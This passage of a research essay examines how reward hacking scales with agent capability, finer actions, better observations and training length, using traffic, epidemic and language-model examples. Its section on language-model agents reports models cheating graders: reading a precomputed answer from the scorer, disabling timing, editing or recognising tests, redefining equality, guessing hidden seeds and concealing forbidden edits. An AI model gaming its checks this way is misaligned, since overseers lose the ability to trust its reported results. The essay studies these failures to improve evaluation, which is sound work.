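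Even these chances assume that the policy keeps trying unusual answers at the same rate, but as training continues, it may become less likely to try an exploit it hasn't tried yet. If a tester already suspects a particular exploit, planting examples of it in the training data, as Lyu and colleagues did, may reveal more than training for thousands of extra steps would.

Longer training won't reveal exploits that the agent lacks the information or control to carry out. In the invented traffic example, if neither waiting car can observe the other, the agent can't make one wait only when the other does, however long it trains.

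## Finer actions and more accurate observations

Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer actions and the COVID agent more accurate observations, without changing the proxy rewards, to see whether limited control and information keep an agent from exploiting its reward. They present both experiments as robustness checks on their network-size results. Each experiment used only one environment, and they plot the outcomes without stating how large the effects were. This is very little direct evidence, so much of the case for varying action resolution and observation accuracy has to come from theory and experiments designed for other purposes.

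### Finer accelerations in traffic

Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration that the traffic agent chose to the nearest multiple of ε, so a smaller ε gives the agent finer control. With ε = 1 m/s², −0.7 becomes −1 and −0.4 becomes 0. With ε = 0.1 m/s², neither value changes.

Coarse rounding makes some manoeuvres impossible. In the invented traffic example, suppose the designers saw cars parking on the ramp and added a large penalty whenever a car stops. The ramp is 120 m long, a car enters it at 10 m/s, and the agent picks a new acceleration once a second. With ε = 1 m/s², the car's speed at each decision is a whole number, so the slowest it can go without stopping is 1 m/s. If it brakes at 3 m/s² for three seconds to reach that speed and then holds it, it reaches the end of the ramp after about 107 seconds and has to merge.

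With ε = 0.1 m/s², the car can brake a little more and creep at 0.3 m/s. When the episode ends after 300 seconds, it has covered about 106 m and is still on the ramp. If both waiting cars do this, mean velocity is about 22.5 m/s, as it was when they parked. The penalty for stopping therefore prevents the exploit only under coarse control.

In the real experiment, the proxy reward stayed about level as the actions became finer, while the true reward fell. This is hard to interpret because a more capable agent should score higher on the reward it trains on. Perhaps two strategies earned almost the same proxy reward. Suppose that with coarse actions, driving as intended earns 20.0 and an exploit earns 19.9, and that finer actions raise the exploit to 20.1. The best proxy reward then rises by only 0.1, which variation between runs could easily hide, but the true reward could fall a long way.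 Alternatively, the agent with finer actions may have driven worse in some way that the proxy doesn't measure, which would also fit the averages.

### More testing in the epidemic

The COVID agent doesn't observe the true number of infections, so Pan and colleagues made its observations more accurate by raising the rate of random testing. The proxy reward again stayed similar, and the true reward, which includes political cost, fell slightly.

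More tests can reveal a wave much sooner. Suppose 20 people in a community of 1,000 are infected without symptoms, and the tests make no errors. If each person has a 2% chance of being tested on a given day, the chance that at least one infected person gets tested that day is 33%. With a 10% testing rate, it is 88%. An agent that learns about a wave earlier can tighten restrictions earlier, as the larger networks did, at a political cost. The same behaviour might explain the fall in true reward here, but a slight fall in one environment could also be chance.

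Raising the testing rate affects the spread of infection as well as the agent's observations. In the simulator that Kompella and colleagues built, the government can ask people who test positive to stay at home, so more testing keeps more infected people away from others even if the agent ignores the results. That should make the epidemic easier to control, so it probably doesn't explain why the true reward fell, but it means the experiment varied two things at once.

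A cleaner experiment would keep the testing rate fixed and change only what the agent sees. The simulator makes this possible because it records the true state of every person. During training, Kompella and colleagues already gave their critic the true infection counts, but they gave the actor only the test results. A tester could give the actor the true counts as well and compare this agent with the original in the same epidemic.

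### What extra precision guarantees

If an agent with finer actions or better sensors can still follow every policy open to a weaker agent, its best achievable proxy reward is at least as high as the weaker agent's, because it can copy that agent's best policy.

For actions, the guarantee requires the finer grid to contain the coarser one. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.5 only adds options, because every multiple of 1 is also a multiple of 0.5, but going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.4 removes some, such as an acceleration of exactly 1 m/s². A tester can keep the guarantee by dividing ε by a whole number each time.

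The more accurate sensor has to provide all the information that the less accurate one does. This holds if the agent could reproduce the worse sensor's readings by adding noise to the better sensor's readings or discarding some of them. For example, an agent that sees test results from 10% of the population can discard four-fifths of them at random to get the kind of data that 2% testing provides. It can then follow any policy designed for 2% testing and do equally well, provided the extra tests don't affect the epidemic itself. If the new sensor is better in one way and worse in another, such as a more accurate test with slower results, the agent is not guaranteed to do as well as before.

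The guarantee is weaker when several decision-makers each have their own observations. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players who share a payoff but see different things. It proves that more informative observations never lower the payoff from optimal play, if "more informative" is defined narrowly enough. Under a broader definition, garbling the players' observations can raise the best payoff they can achieve. This limit matters for a test in which a separate agent drives each car, but not when one agent sees all the observations and controls every car.

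Nothing similar holds for the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defines hackability relative to a set of policies, so a proxy that is safe on a small set can become hackable when the set grows. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, while the proxy counts clean rooms. The table applies these values to three invented robots, each able to do everything the previous one can.

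| What the robot can clean | What earns the most proxy reward | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one room | Any one room | 1 | 1, 1.5 or 3 |
| Any one room, or the attic and bedroom together | Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| Any combination of rooms | All three rooms | 3 | 5.5 |

For the first robot, the proxy is unhackable because cleaning any room earns more than cleaning nothing under both rewards, and the proxy rewards every room equally. The second robot cleans the attic and bedroom, even though cleaning only the kitchen would earn more true reward. If the first robot happened to clean the kitchen, the upgrade lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5. The next upgrade raises it to 5.5, so extra capability can cause a failure and then remove it.

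One might hope to make a reward safe by keeping the agent's actions coarse. Suppose an agent follows a fixed rule in ten situations. With five possible accelerations it has about 10 million policies, and with nine it has about 3.5 billion. Both sets are finite. According to a corrected theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), almost any finite set of policies allows a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. (The exception is a set in which the policies' visit counts, meaning how often they take each action in each situation, all lie on one line.)

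But the theorem only guarantees that such a proxy exists, and the designer may have chosen a different one. Agents trained with PPO also choose randomly among their actions, with probabilities that training can adjust continuously. Even an agent with only five accelerations therefore has infinitely many policies, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### When finer control adds little

The guarantee concerns the best policy available, which a learning algorithm may never find. Finer actions also don't always improve the best policy. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) restricted simulated robots to the largest possible push in either direction on each joint. With four training algorithms, including PPO, these robots did about as well on most tasks as robots that could also choose any push in between. The unrestricted robots often learned to use mostly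 the extremes.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the agent can choose any action a between −1 and 1, and that the action affects the motion linearly. At each moment, the best action is the one that maximises

b × a − c(a)

where b is the gain in future reward per unit of action and c(a) is the cost of acting. If acting costs nothing, the best action is 1 when b is positive and −1 when b is negative, so the actions in between add nothing. If the cost is a² and b = 0.6, the best action is 0.3, which earns 0.09. An agent limited to −1, 0 and 1 can do no better than 0, which earns nothing. With multiples of 0.5 the best it can earn is 0.05, and with multiples of 0.1 it can reach the full 0.09.

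Finer actions therefore help most when the reward discourages large actions, as a traffic reward does if it penalises acceleration. But if a proxy penalises acceleration too little, the agent may return to extreme actions. With a penalty of w × a², the best action is b/(2w), so at b = 0.6 the agent chooses an extreme action once w is 0.3 or less. An agent with coarse actions would then behave as badly as one with fine actions, and raising the resolution would reveal nothing new about this flaw.

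Coarse actions can even help an agent explore. Seyde and colleagues made some tasks harder by rewarding only success and penalizing large actions. The unrestricted robots learned to make only small movements and never found the reward. The robots limited to extreme actions couldn't do this, so they kept moving vigorously and solved the tasks. A tester who tries only finer actions could therefore miss an exploit.

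### When finer control is harder to learn

An agent can also gain finer control by acting more often. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) found in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that two standard algorithms, DQN and DDPG, got worse or less reliable on several tasks as the time between actions shrank, even though acting more often should in principle only improve performance.

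Both algorithms estimate how much total reward will follow each possible action, then favour the action with the highest estimate. When each action lasts only a moment, the estimates are almost equal. If accelerating for one second is worth 1 point more than braking, accelerating for a hundredth of a second is worth only about 0.01 points more. A network whose estimates are off by 0.1 can't reliably rank the two actions.

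Random exploration also becomes less effective, because brief random actions cancel out. If an agent picks an independent random acceleration of about 1 m/s² every second, a car's speed typically changes by about 3.2 m/s over ten seconds. Picking a new one every hundredth of a second reduces the typical change to 0.32 m/s. The agent is then much less likely to discover an exploit that requires steady braking, even though it has finer control.

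A tester who shortens the time step also has to adjust the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead, which is 100 seconds with one-second steps but only 10 seconds with steps of a tenth of a second. Keeping the 100-second horizon with the shorter steps requires a factor of about 0.999. Otherwise, the agent with finer actions has a shorter horizon and may overlook an exploit that takes a minute to produce a reward.

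Tallec and colleagues' results don't contradict the traffic result, because they didn't test PPO, the algorithm that trained the traffic and COVID agents in 2022, and they changed how often the agent acts, while Pan and colleagues changed how precisely it acts. But Tallec and colleagues' results show that a run with finer control that shows no problems is weak evidence that the reward is sound, unless the tester checks that the agent learned to use the extra control.

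### Exploits that depend on precise movement

Some well-documented exploits require precise or very fast movement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of simulated evolution producing surprising solutions. Simulated evolution keeps and varies the highest-scoring candidates, so it can exploit a flawed score much as reinforcement learning does.

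In one account, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that advanced in small time steps and calculated each new position approximately. The approximation worked for ordinary movement, but its errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others, evolved to jump, struck the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. During the development of the video game NERO, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls.

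Another exploit depended on large time steps. To save computation, a simulator for soft robots took larger steps when a robot had fewer cells. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so large that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells out with a strong force, which the robots used to vibrate across the floor. A tester who shortened the time steps would have removed this exploit. The time step is a separate setting from the agent's control over its actions, and changing the time step alters the environment.

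Better observations can matter in the same way. In an experiment with digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves), the researcher Charles Ofria tested each mutant separately and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The tests always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the tests but still replicated faster outside them. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. They then evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so some still passed the tests.

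More accurate observations don't help with every exploit, though. In another experiment, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so some networks ignored almost everything they could sense and did the opposite of whatever had been right the last time.

Lehman and colleagues chose their accounts from 90 submissions for being striking, and the experiments did not compare agents with different levels of precision. The collection shows that such exploits exist, but not how often greater precision leads to one.

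### What a language model can see and edit

A language model agent's observations include anything it can read about how its work will be graded, and its actions include every file it can edit and every program it can run. Giving it access to the grader is a little different from giving a car finer control, because an agent that edits its tests changes how the reward is computed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* treats such tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

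METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to get around, and may also have put the idea of doing so into the model's context.

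One of o3's exploits depended on both seeing the grader and being able to act on it. The task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code had already computed the correct answer for comparison, so o3's program searched the running process for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the function the scorer used to measure time. If the program had run in a separate process, o3 could not have used the stored answer even if it knew about it.

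But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visibility. METR says that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and that they use different scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools). METR staff also read every RE-Bench run in the three groups of tasks where suspiciously high scores had revealed hacking, while on HCAST they reviewed only runs that another model had flagged. This difference in review may account for part of the gap, though probably not for a factor of 43.

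The hacking rate can vary widely even when the scoring function is visible. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that o3 hacked in all ten runs of one RE-Bench task. After the experimenter added a sentence saying that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 hacked in three of ten runs. The replication had no condition with a hidden scorer, so it can't show how much of the original rate was due to the scorer being visible.

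A more direct test comes from Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, who varied access to the tests while keeping the tasks the same. Because the tests contradict the written instructions, any solution that passes must have cheated. The models worked on real software problems under three conditions:

- **Full access:** the model can read and edit the tests, although its instructions forbid editing.
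- **Read-only:** the model can read the tests, and the researchers undo any edits before scoring.
- **Hidden:** the model can't see the tests.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those problems and stopped them from passing by editing tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing. The models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a particular test, or redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeds. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, so read-only access would probably restrain them less.

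The near-zero rate for hidden tests is partly due to how the benchmark measures cheating. It counts only attempts that pass, so a model that tried to cheat and failed would count as honest, and a model can hardly pass a contradictory test it has never seen.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the tools and feedback the models had. On the software problems, more elaborate scaffolding with more tools raised both honest performance and cheating. Giving the models feedback on failed attempts and a chance to resubmit also raised both. The average pass rate on the solvable problems rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on one set of impossible problems rose from 33% to 38%.

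By contrast, giving the models the option to stop and flag a task for human attention cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. As with the cleaning robots, adding actions can give an agent a better honest choice as well as a new exploit.

How often a model cheats also depends on how easy the exploit is to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play the word game Wordle on a computer that also contained a file with the solution. The test had six levels, ranging from a file in plain view to one that was encrypted and buried among many folders. The hacking rate fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two of the models opened it in every run at the easiest level and in none at any other level. A tester who hid the file even slightly would have concluded that those two models don't cheat.

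A model that can't see how it will be graded may look for the answer. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, agents can't see the grading, and a separate clean copy of the code and checks produces the score. One agent tried to recover hidden answers by guessing the private seeds used to generate them. Another edited a program that collected its changes, to hide the ones it wasn't allowed to make. Neither succeeded, and no tampering with the grader raised a score. Attempts were rare, and the model that tried most often did so in 5.3% of runs. Eight attempts of other kinds did earn some reward before the researchers set it to zero.

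All of these benchmarks, and the small replication, test models after training. As METR points out, a model receives no reward for its score on such a test, so any cheating reflects habits from earlier training. The results show only how a trained model responds to a visible or editable grader, while a scaling experiment on these two axes would need to find out whether a model trained with that access discovers exploits it would otherwise miss.

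Developers do restrict access during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each submitted code change in a separate environment, so that the model couldn't carry changes to its own environment into the grader. Beam's developers also removed the later project history, which could have revealed the reference solution. To measure the effect of such restrictions, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with access to the tests and one without, then score both on tests that neither has seen. Loosening the restrictions in this way would be the closest language-model equivalent of the 2022 experiments with ε and the testing rate.

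## Why behaviour can change abruptly

Pan and colleagues counted four phase transitions among their nine proxies, in which the kind of behaviour changed and true reward dropped sharply. They mark the transitions as lines on their plots but give no numerical cut-off for "sharp", so another reader might have counted a different number. They describe the new behaviour for only two of the four, the cars parked on the ramp and the early restrictions in the COVID environment. Restricting earlier is arguably a change of degree, so the parked cars may be the only clear change in kind.

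An agent's behaviour can also change abruptly within one training run, from behaving well at one checkpoint to exploiting the reward a few dozen steps later. This kind of jump depends on how fast training moves from one strategy to another, whereas a jump between network sizes depends on which strategy training ends up with.

### Two competing strategies

In this invented example, an agent can follow either of two strategies. Honest work earns a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 10. The exploit earns a proxy reward of 12 and a true reward of 2 if it succeeds, and zero on both if it fails. If the agent succeeds with probability s, the exploit's expected proxy reward is 12s, which exceeds the 10 from honest work once s is above about 0.83.

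| Success rate, s | Expected proxy from the exploit | Better strategy | Agent's proxy reward | Agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.0 | Honest | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.80 | 9.6 | Honest | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.84 | 10.1 | Exploit | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 10.8 | Exploit | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.00 | 12.0 | Exploit | 12.0 | 2.0 |

Between s = 0.80 and s = 0.84 the agent becomes only slightly more skilled and its proxy reward barely changes, but its true reward falls by 83%. At the skill level where the agent switches strategies, both strategies earn the same proxy reward but can earn different true rewards, so only the true reward can jump.

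The switch is still abrupt if the agent can mix the two strategies. An agent that uses the exploit in a share p of episodes has an expected proxy reward of 10(1 − p) + 12sp. This is linear in p, so the best share is either 0 or 1 unless both strategies have the same expected reward.

The switch is abrupt only if there is no good strategy between the old one and the new one. In the invented traffic example, holding back one car earned less than holding back both or neither. In glucose control, a slightly more capable agent can give slightly more insulin. This was the only case in which the true reward fell without a phase transition. That fits this explanation, but the glucose agent's training algorithm rewarded varied actions, which could also have made the change more gradual.

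The model differs from Pan and colleagues' findings in one respect. They report that the proxy reward rises rapidly at the threshold, while in the model it rises without a jump. The spacing of the tested sizes could explain the difference. If s is 0.7 for one network and 1.0 for the next, the proxy reward goes from 10 to 12 with no size tested in between.

Alternatively, an agent may be slow to find the exploit during training. An agent that could execute it with s = 0.95 would gain by switching, but stays honest if it never tries the exploit. If a larger network does try it, the reward jumps from 10 to at least 11.4. The threshold then reflects the ability to discover the exploit, and a small network might use the exploit too if someone showed it how.

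*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a more formal model, in which an agent divides its resources between doing the task and weakening the evaluation. It conjectures a capability threshold below which the agent puts no resources into weakening the evaluation. The argument is that extra honest work brings diminishing returns while the benefit of manipulation grows with capability, so at some point manipulation becomes worthwhile. The proof is incomplete because it does not yet show that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily. Even if the threshold exists, the true reward need not drop sharply there, since an agent just above it might divert only a tiny share of its resources.

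### The geometry of a turning point

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation of why this happens to trained agents in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

A policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. This list, written η, gives the coordinates of a point. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, J(π) = η · R, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and policies further along that direction earn more. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and the policy at each corner never chooses at random.

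Training on the proxy moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the polytope. The point then slides along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy most. If the proxy and true rewards are less than 90° apart and training starts inside the polytope, the true reward rises until the point reaches the first face. After that, the true reward may rise or fall, and the point changes direction again at each new face.

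Training on a proxy reward can raise the true reward at first and then lower it, as a two-dimensional example shows. The proxy reward is y and the true reward is x + y, so their directions are 45° apart. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves straight up to a sloping face at (0, 3), where both rewards are 3. To increase the proxy reward further, the point must move along the face, two units left for each unit up. At the corner, (−4, 5), the proxy reward is 5 but the true reward is only 1. On a steeper face, with one unit left for every two up, the true reward would have kept rising.

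Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule from this picture. The designers don't need to know the true reward, only that its direction lies within some angle θ of the proxy's. They stop at the first policy πᵢ for which the next step would gain too little proxy reward for the distance it covers:

[J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖R‖

Here J is the expected proxy reward, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's vector, excluding any part that no policy can affect. In the example, the gain per unit of distance is 1 on the way up and 0.45 along the face. With θ = 45° the limit is 0.71, so training stops at the face. On the steeper face the gain would be 0.89, so training would continue.

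The rule often stops too early because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle. If the true reward had been y − x, which is also 45° from the proxy, continuing to the corner would have raised it from 3 to 9. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. It also requires an estimate of η, which is noisy and takes substantial resources to obtain for a large system, and it guarantees nothing if the designers choose too small an angle.

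A turn at a face can start a decline, but it doesn't cause a sudden drop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of the proxy increases, so the peak can be smooth, like the ones Gao and colleagues measured.

Behaviour can change abruptly when the trained policy jumps from one corner to another. In one small example, Karwowski and colleagues compared proxies at different angles to the true reward, and the fully trained policy jumped to a different corner once the angle passed a critical value. A more capable agent could produce the same effect under a fixed reward, because it can reach points that a weaker agent can't. In the two-strategy example, the exploit is a corner that moves outwards as s rises and overtakes the honest corner at s = 0.83. Karwowski and colleagues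 didn't test the effect of capability, since their experiments varied how strongly they optimised the policy but never the size of the agent.

### How a rare exploit takes over a training run

When an exploit receives credit, the policy produces it more often, so it receives more credit. In the simplest case, the odds of the exploit, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor at each step. If the factor is e^0.2 (about 1.22) and the exploit starts at 0.1% of answers, it reaches 50% after ln(999)/0.2 steps, or about 35. The table uses the rewards from the two-strategy example and assumes the exploit always succeeds.

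| Step | Share of answers with the exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 5% | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 29% | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| 35 | 52% | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| 40 | 75% | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 96% | 11.9 | 2.3 |

The odds grow at the same rate throughout, although the true reward seems to change abruptly at around step 25 when plotted.

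The simplifying assumption is that each update multiplies a strategy's odds by a constant factor. This requires two fixed strategies, a constant difference in reward between them, and a factor that depends only on that difference.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for treating the strategies as fixed. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to respond as "Alice" or "Bob", each about half the time. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, the model almost always responded as Alice. Its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, although the underlying questions were the same. Training had mostly selected one of two existing strategies. But the researchers had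 made both strategies about equally common beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how a rare one becomes common.

The assumption that the odds grow by a constant factor is doubtful for a rare exploit. Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical model in which training adjusts the weights of fixed strategies by ordinary gradient ascent. With two strategies, the logarithm of the odds grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the exploit. This growth is about 250 times slower when p is 0.1% than when it is 50%. An exploit that starts at 0.1% therefore takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%, compared with only 1.5 times as long if the odds grew by a constant factor.

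The exploit also eventually takes over more suddenly under this model. If it again went from 0.1% to 50% in 35 steps, it would be at only about 0.2% at step 20 and 4% at step 34.

Experiments show signs of both patterns. If an exploit's share grows by a constant factor of e^0.2 per step, doubling its starting share saves about 3.5 steps. This fits Prime Intellect's results for the more common hidden words but not for the rarer ones. Lyu and colleagues found that the onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so halving the exposure doubled the wait. Each exploit that took hold first had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by onset. GRPO gives extra credit for a lone success, which should help rare exploits, but evidently not enough to make the growth factor constant.

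Chance also matters while an exploit is rare. If 0.1% of answers use it and each step samples 128 answers, it appears about once every eight steps, and an early appearance or a long gap can shift the whole curve. Deng and colleagues trained ten runs for each of eight training recipes. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict that of the other five with the same recipe, the average error was 24%.

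The agent's skill at the exploit can also change during a run. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models that could rewrite the tests that scored them. The models first tried this and failed, then went back to solving the problems, and later tried rewriting the tests again and succeeded. The two-strategy model produces this pattern if s starts below the switching point and crosses it during training. A jump within a run can therefore have the same cause as a jump between network sizes.

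### Whether the jumps are real

Some sharp jumps may come from the way researchers measure behaviour. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this about emergent abilities, which small language models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have.

If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability q, and only a perfect answer counts, its accuracy is about q¹⁰. As q rises steadily through 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. A short test would probably record the 0.6% as zero, which makes the later rise look even more sudden. Testing too few large models can have the same effect.

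When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

Other researchers dispute how much this explanation accounts for. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points on two exam-style benchmarks even with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the index that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models give an index of only 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence.

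The objection applies to some results on reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues used fixed cut-offs to decide which programs were hacks, so a gradual decline in quality could look sudden as programs crossed them. They did see an intermediate stage before outright hacking became dominant, in which more programs passed the incomplete tests but only some of the full ones.

This argument applies less well to the 2022 traffic result, because mean commute time has no pass mark. Anyone watching the simulator can also see whether the cars merge or stop, whatever the score. Sometimes an all-or-nothing outcome is also what matters. If an exploit takes ten correct moves in a row, each with probability q, it succeeds with probability s = q¹⁰. Raising q from 0.98 to 0.99 raises s from 0.82 to 0.90, past the switching point. The agent's skill has grown smoothly, but it now uses the exploit and leaves cars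 stuck on the ramp.

Variation between runs is harder to rule out as a cause of an apparent jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that succeeded and those that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a plot of one run per size could show a sudden jump. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure, so the choice of metric didn't create them.

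Another of their experiments is closer to reward hacking, because two strategies fitted the training examples. The models learned to turn statements into questions, which they could do either by following the structure of the sentence or by using a simpler rule based on word order. Tests on new sentences showed which rule each model had learned. Models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy and applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%, even though they were all the same size and had the same kind of training data. Those that scored 100% followed sentence structure, while those that scored 0% had learned the word-order rule.

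A gradual change in the odds of reward hacking can therefore easily look like a phase transition. Suppose the chance that a run finds the exploit rises through 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five network sizes, and a tester trains one agent of each size. The tester has a 57% chance of seeing a clean threshold, with no agent below it exploiting the reward and every agent above it doing so. The cars in the larger agents' simulations would really be parked, so describing that behaviour can't show whether the odds changed abruptly or gradually.

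### Experiments that could settle it

Repeated runs at closely spaced sizes would separate the three explanations. They predict different results for the traffic agents:

| Cause of the apparent jump | Repeated runs at one size | As networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| Competing strategies | Nearly all behave alike, except near the threshold | Nearly all switch at about the same size |
| Luck in finding the exploit | Some merge and others park | The share that park rises gradually |
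| The choice of measure | All behave much alike | Cars wait gradually longer on the ramp |

The tester should record both the rewards and a continuous measure of behaviour, such as how many seconds each car spends on the ramp. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears when the metric, the prompt or the subset of tasks changes, and whether a mechanism explains it.

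The mechanism in the two-strategy model can be tested. A researcher could reward small networks directly for parking the cars, estimate s from how well they do it, and then switch them back to the ordinary proxy. If they kept parking and earned more proxy reward than small networks that merge, small networks must have had the skill all along and only failed to discover the exploit. If they went back to merging, size probably limits the skill itself. Pan and colleagues report no such experiment, so the parked cars show that behaviour can change in kind, but not how sharp the threshold is.

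### What weaker agents can't reveal

If competing strategies cause the jump, the true rewards of weaker agents can't be used to predict it. In the two-strategy example, every agent with s below 0.83 has a true reward of exactly 10. Any reasonable trend line predicts 10 for the next agent, which earns 1.7. Testing more weak agents, or measuring their rewards more precisely, would only make the designers more confident in the wrong prediction. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety, and they call for better ways to identify new behaviour before it dominates.

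Weaker agents are more informative if the jump occurs because finding the exploit depends on luck. Suppose 10% of runs with a small network find it. A single run would probably miss it, but 20 runs would have an 88% chance of finding it at least once. Repeating runs helps only if the network is large enough to learn the exploit. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, no single-layer model learned to handle longer numbers, however wide it was, and more runs at that depth would not have helped.

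Within a run, the exploit rate is better to extrapolate from than the average reward. At step 20 of the growth example, the true reward has fallen by only 4%, which is easy to mistake for noise, but a sample of 200 answers would contain about ten exploits. EleutherAI measured a rise in the exploit rate while fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits. For kinds of exploit that were not in the training data, the rate rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 1.1% at checkpoint 25 and 35% at checkpoint 76. The first increase was about 38-fold and the second about 32-fold, but only the second would be easy to see on a plot with a linear scale.

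EleutherAI could measure these rates because it had designed the exploits and knew what to count. Designers who don't know what an exploit looks like can't count it in a weak agent's answers, so they may first have to train an agent capable enough to use it often.

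## Whether a stronger agent's exploits forecast the planned agent's

If the stronger agent exploits the reward, the designers still have to work out what this means for the planned agent, which may be smaller, train for less time or see less of its environment. The exploit can support three forecasts, and each needs different evidence.

| Forecast | In the traffic example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
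| Existence: the reward contains an exploit | Parking cars raises mean velocity and lengthens journeys | One confirmed exploit |
| Identity: the planned policy will learn a particular exploit | The planned policy will park its cars | A list of exploits, written down before the planned policy trains |
| Timing: exploitation will start at a particular size or step | The planned policy will start parking cars at about step 5,000 | A size or step with a margin of error, also written down beforehand |

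Even if an agent was told to cheat, somebody has to check that an apparent exploit fails the intended goal. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for code changes that would pass a project's tests without fixing the reported bug. When the model couldn't see the reference fix, 28 of the 91 changes that passed matched it.

A forecast about the planned policy can go wrong in two ways. The counts below are invented and cover 40 rewards.

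| | Planned policy exploits the reward | Planned policy doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger agent exploits it** | Hit: 12 | False alarm: 13 |
| **Stronger agent doesn't** | Miss: 3 | Correct all-clear: 12 |

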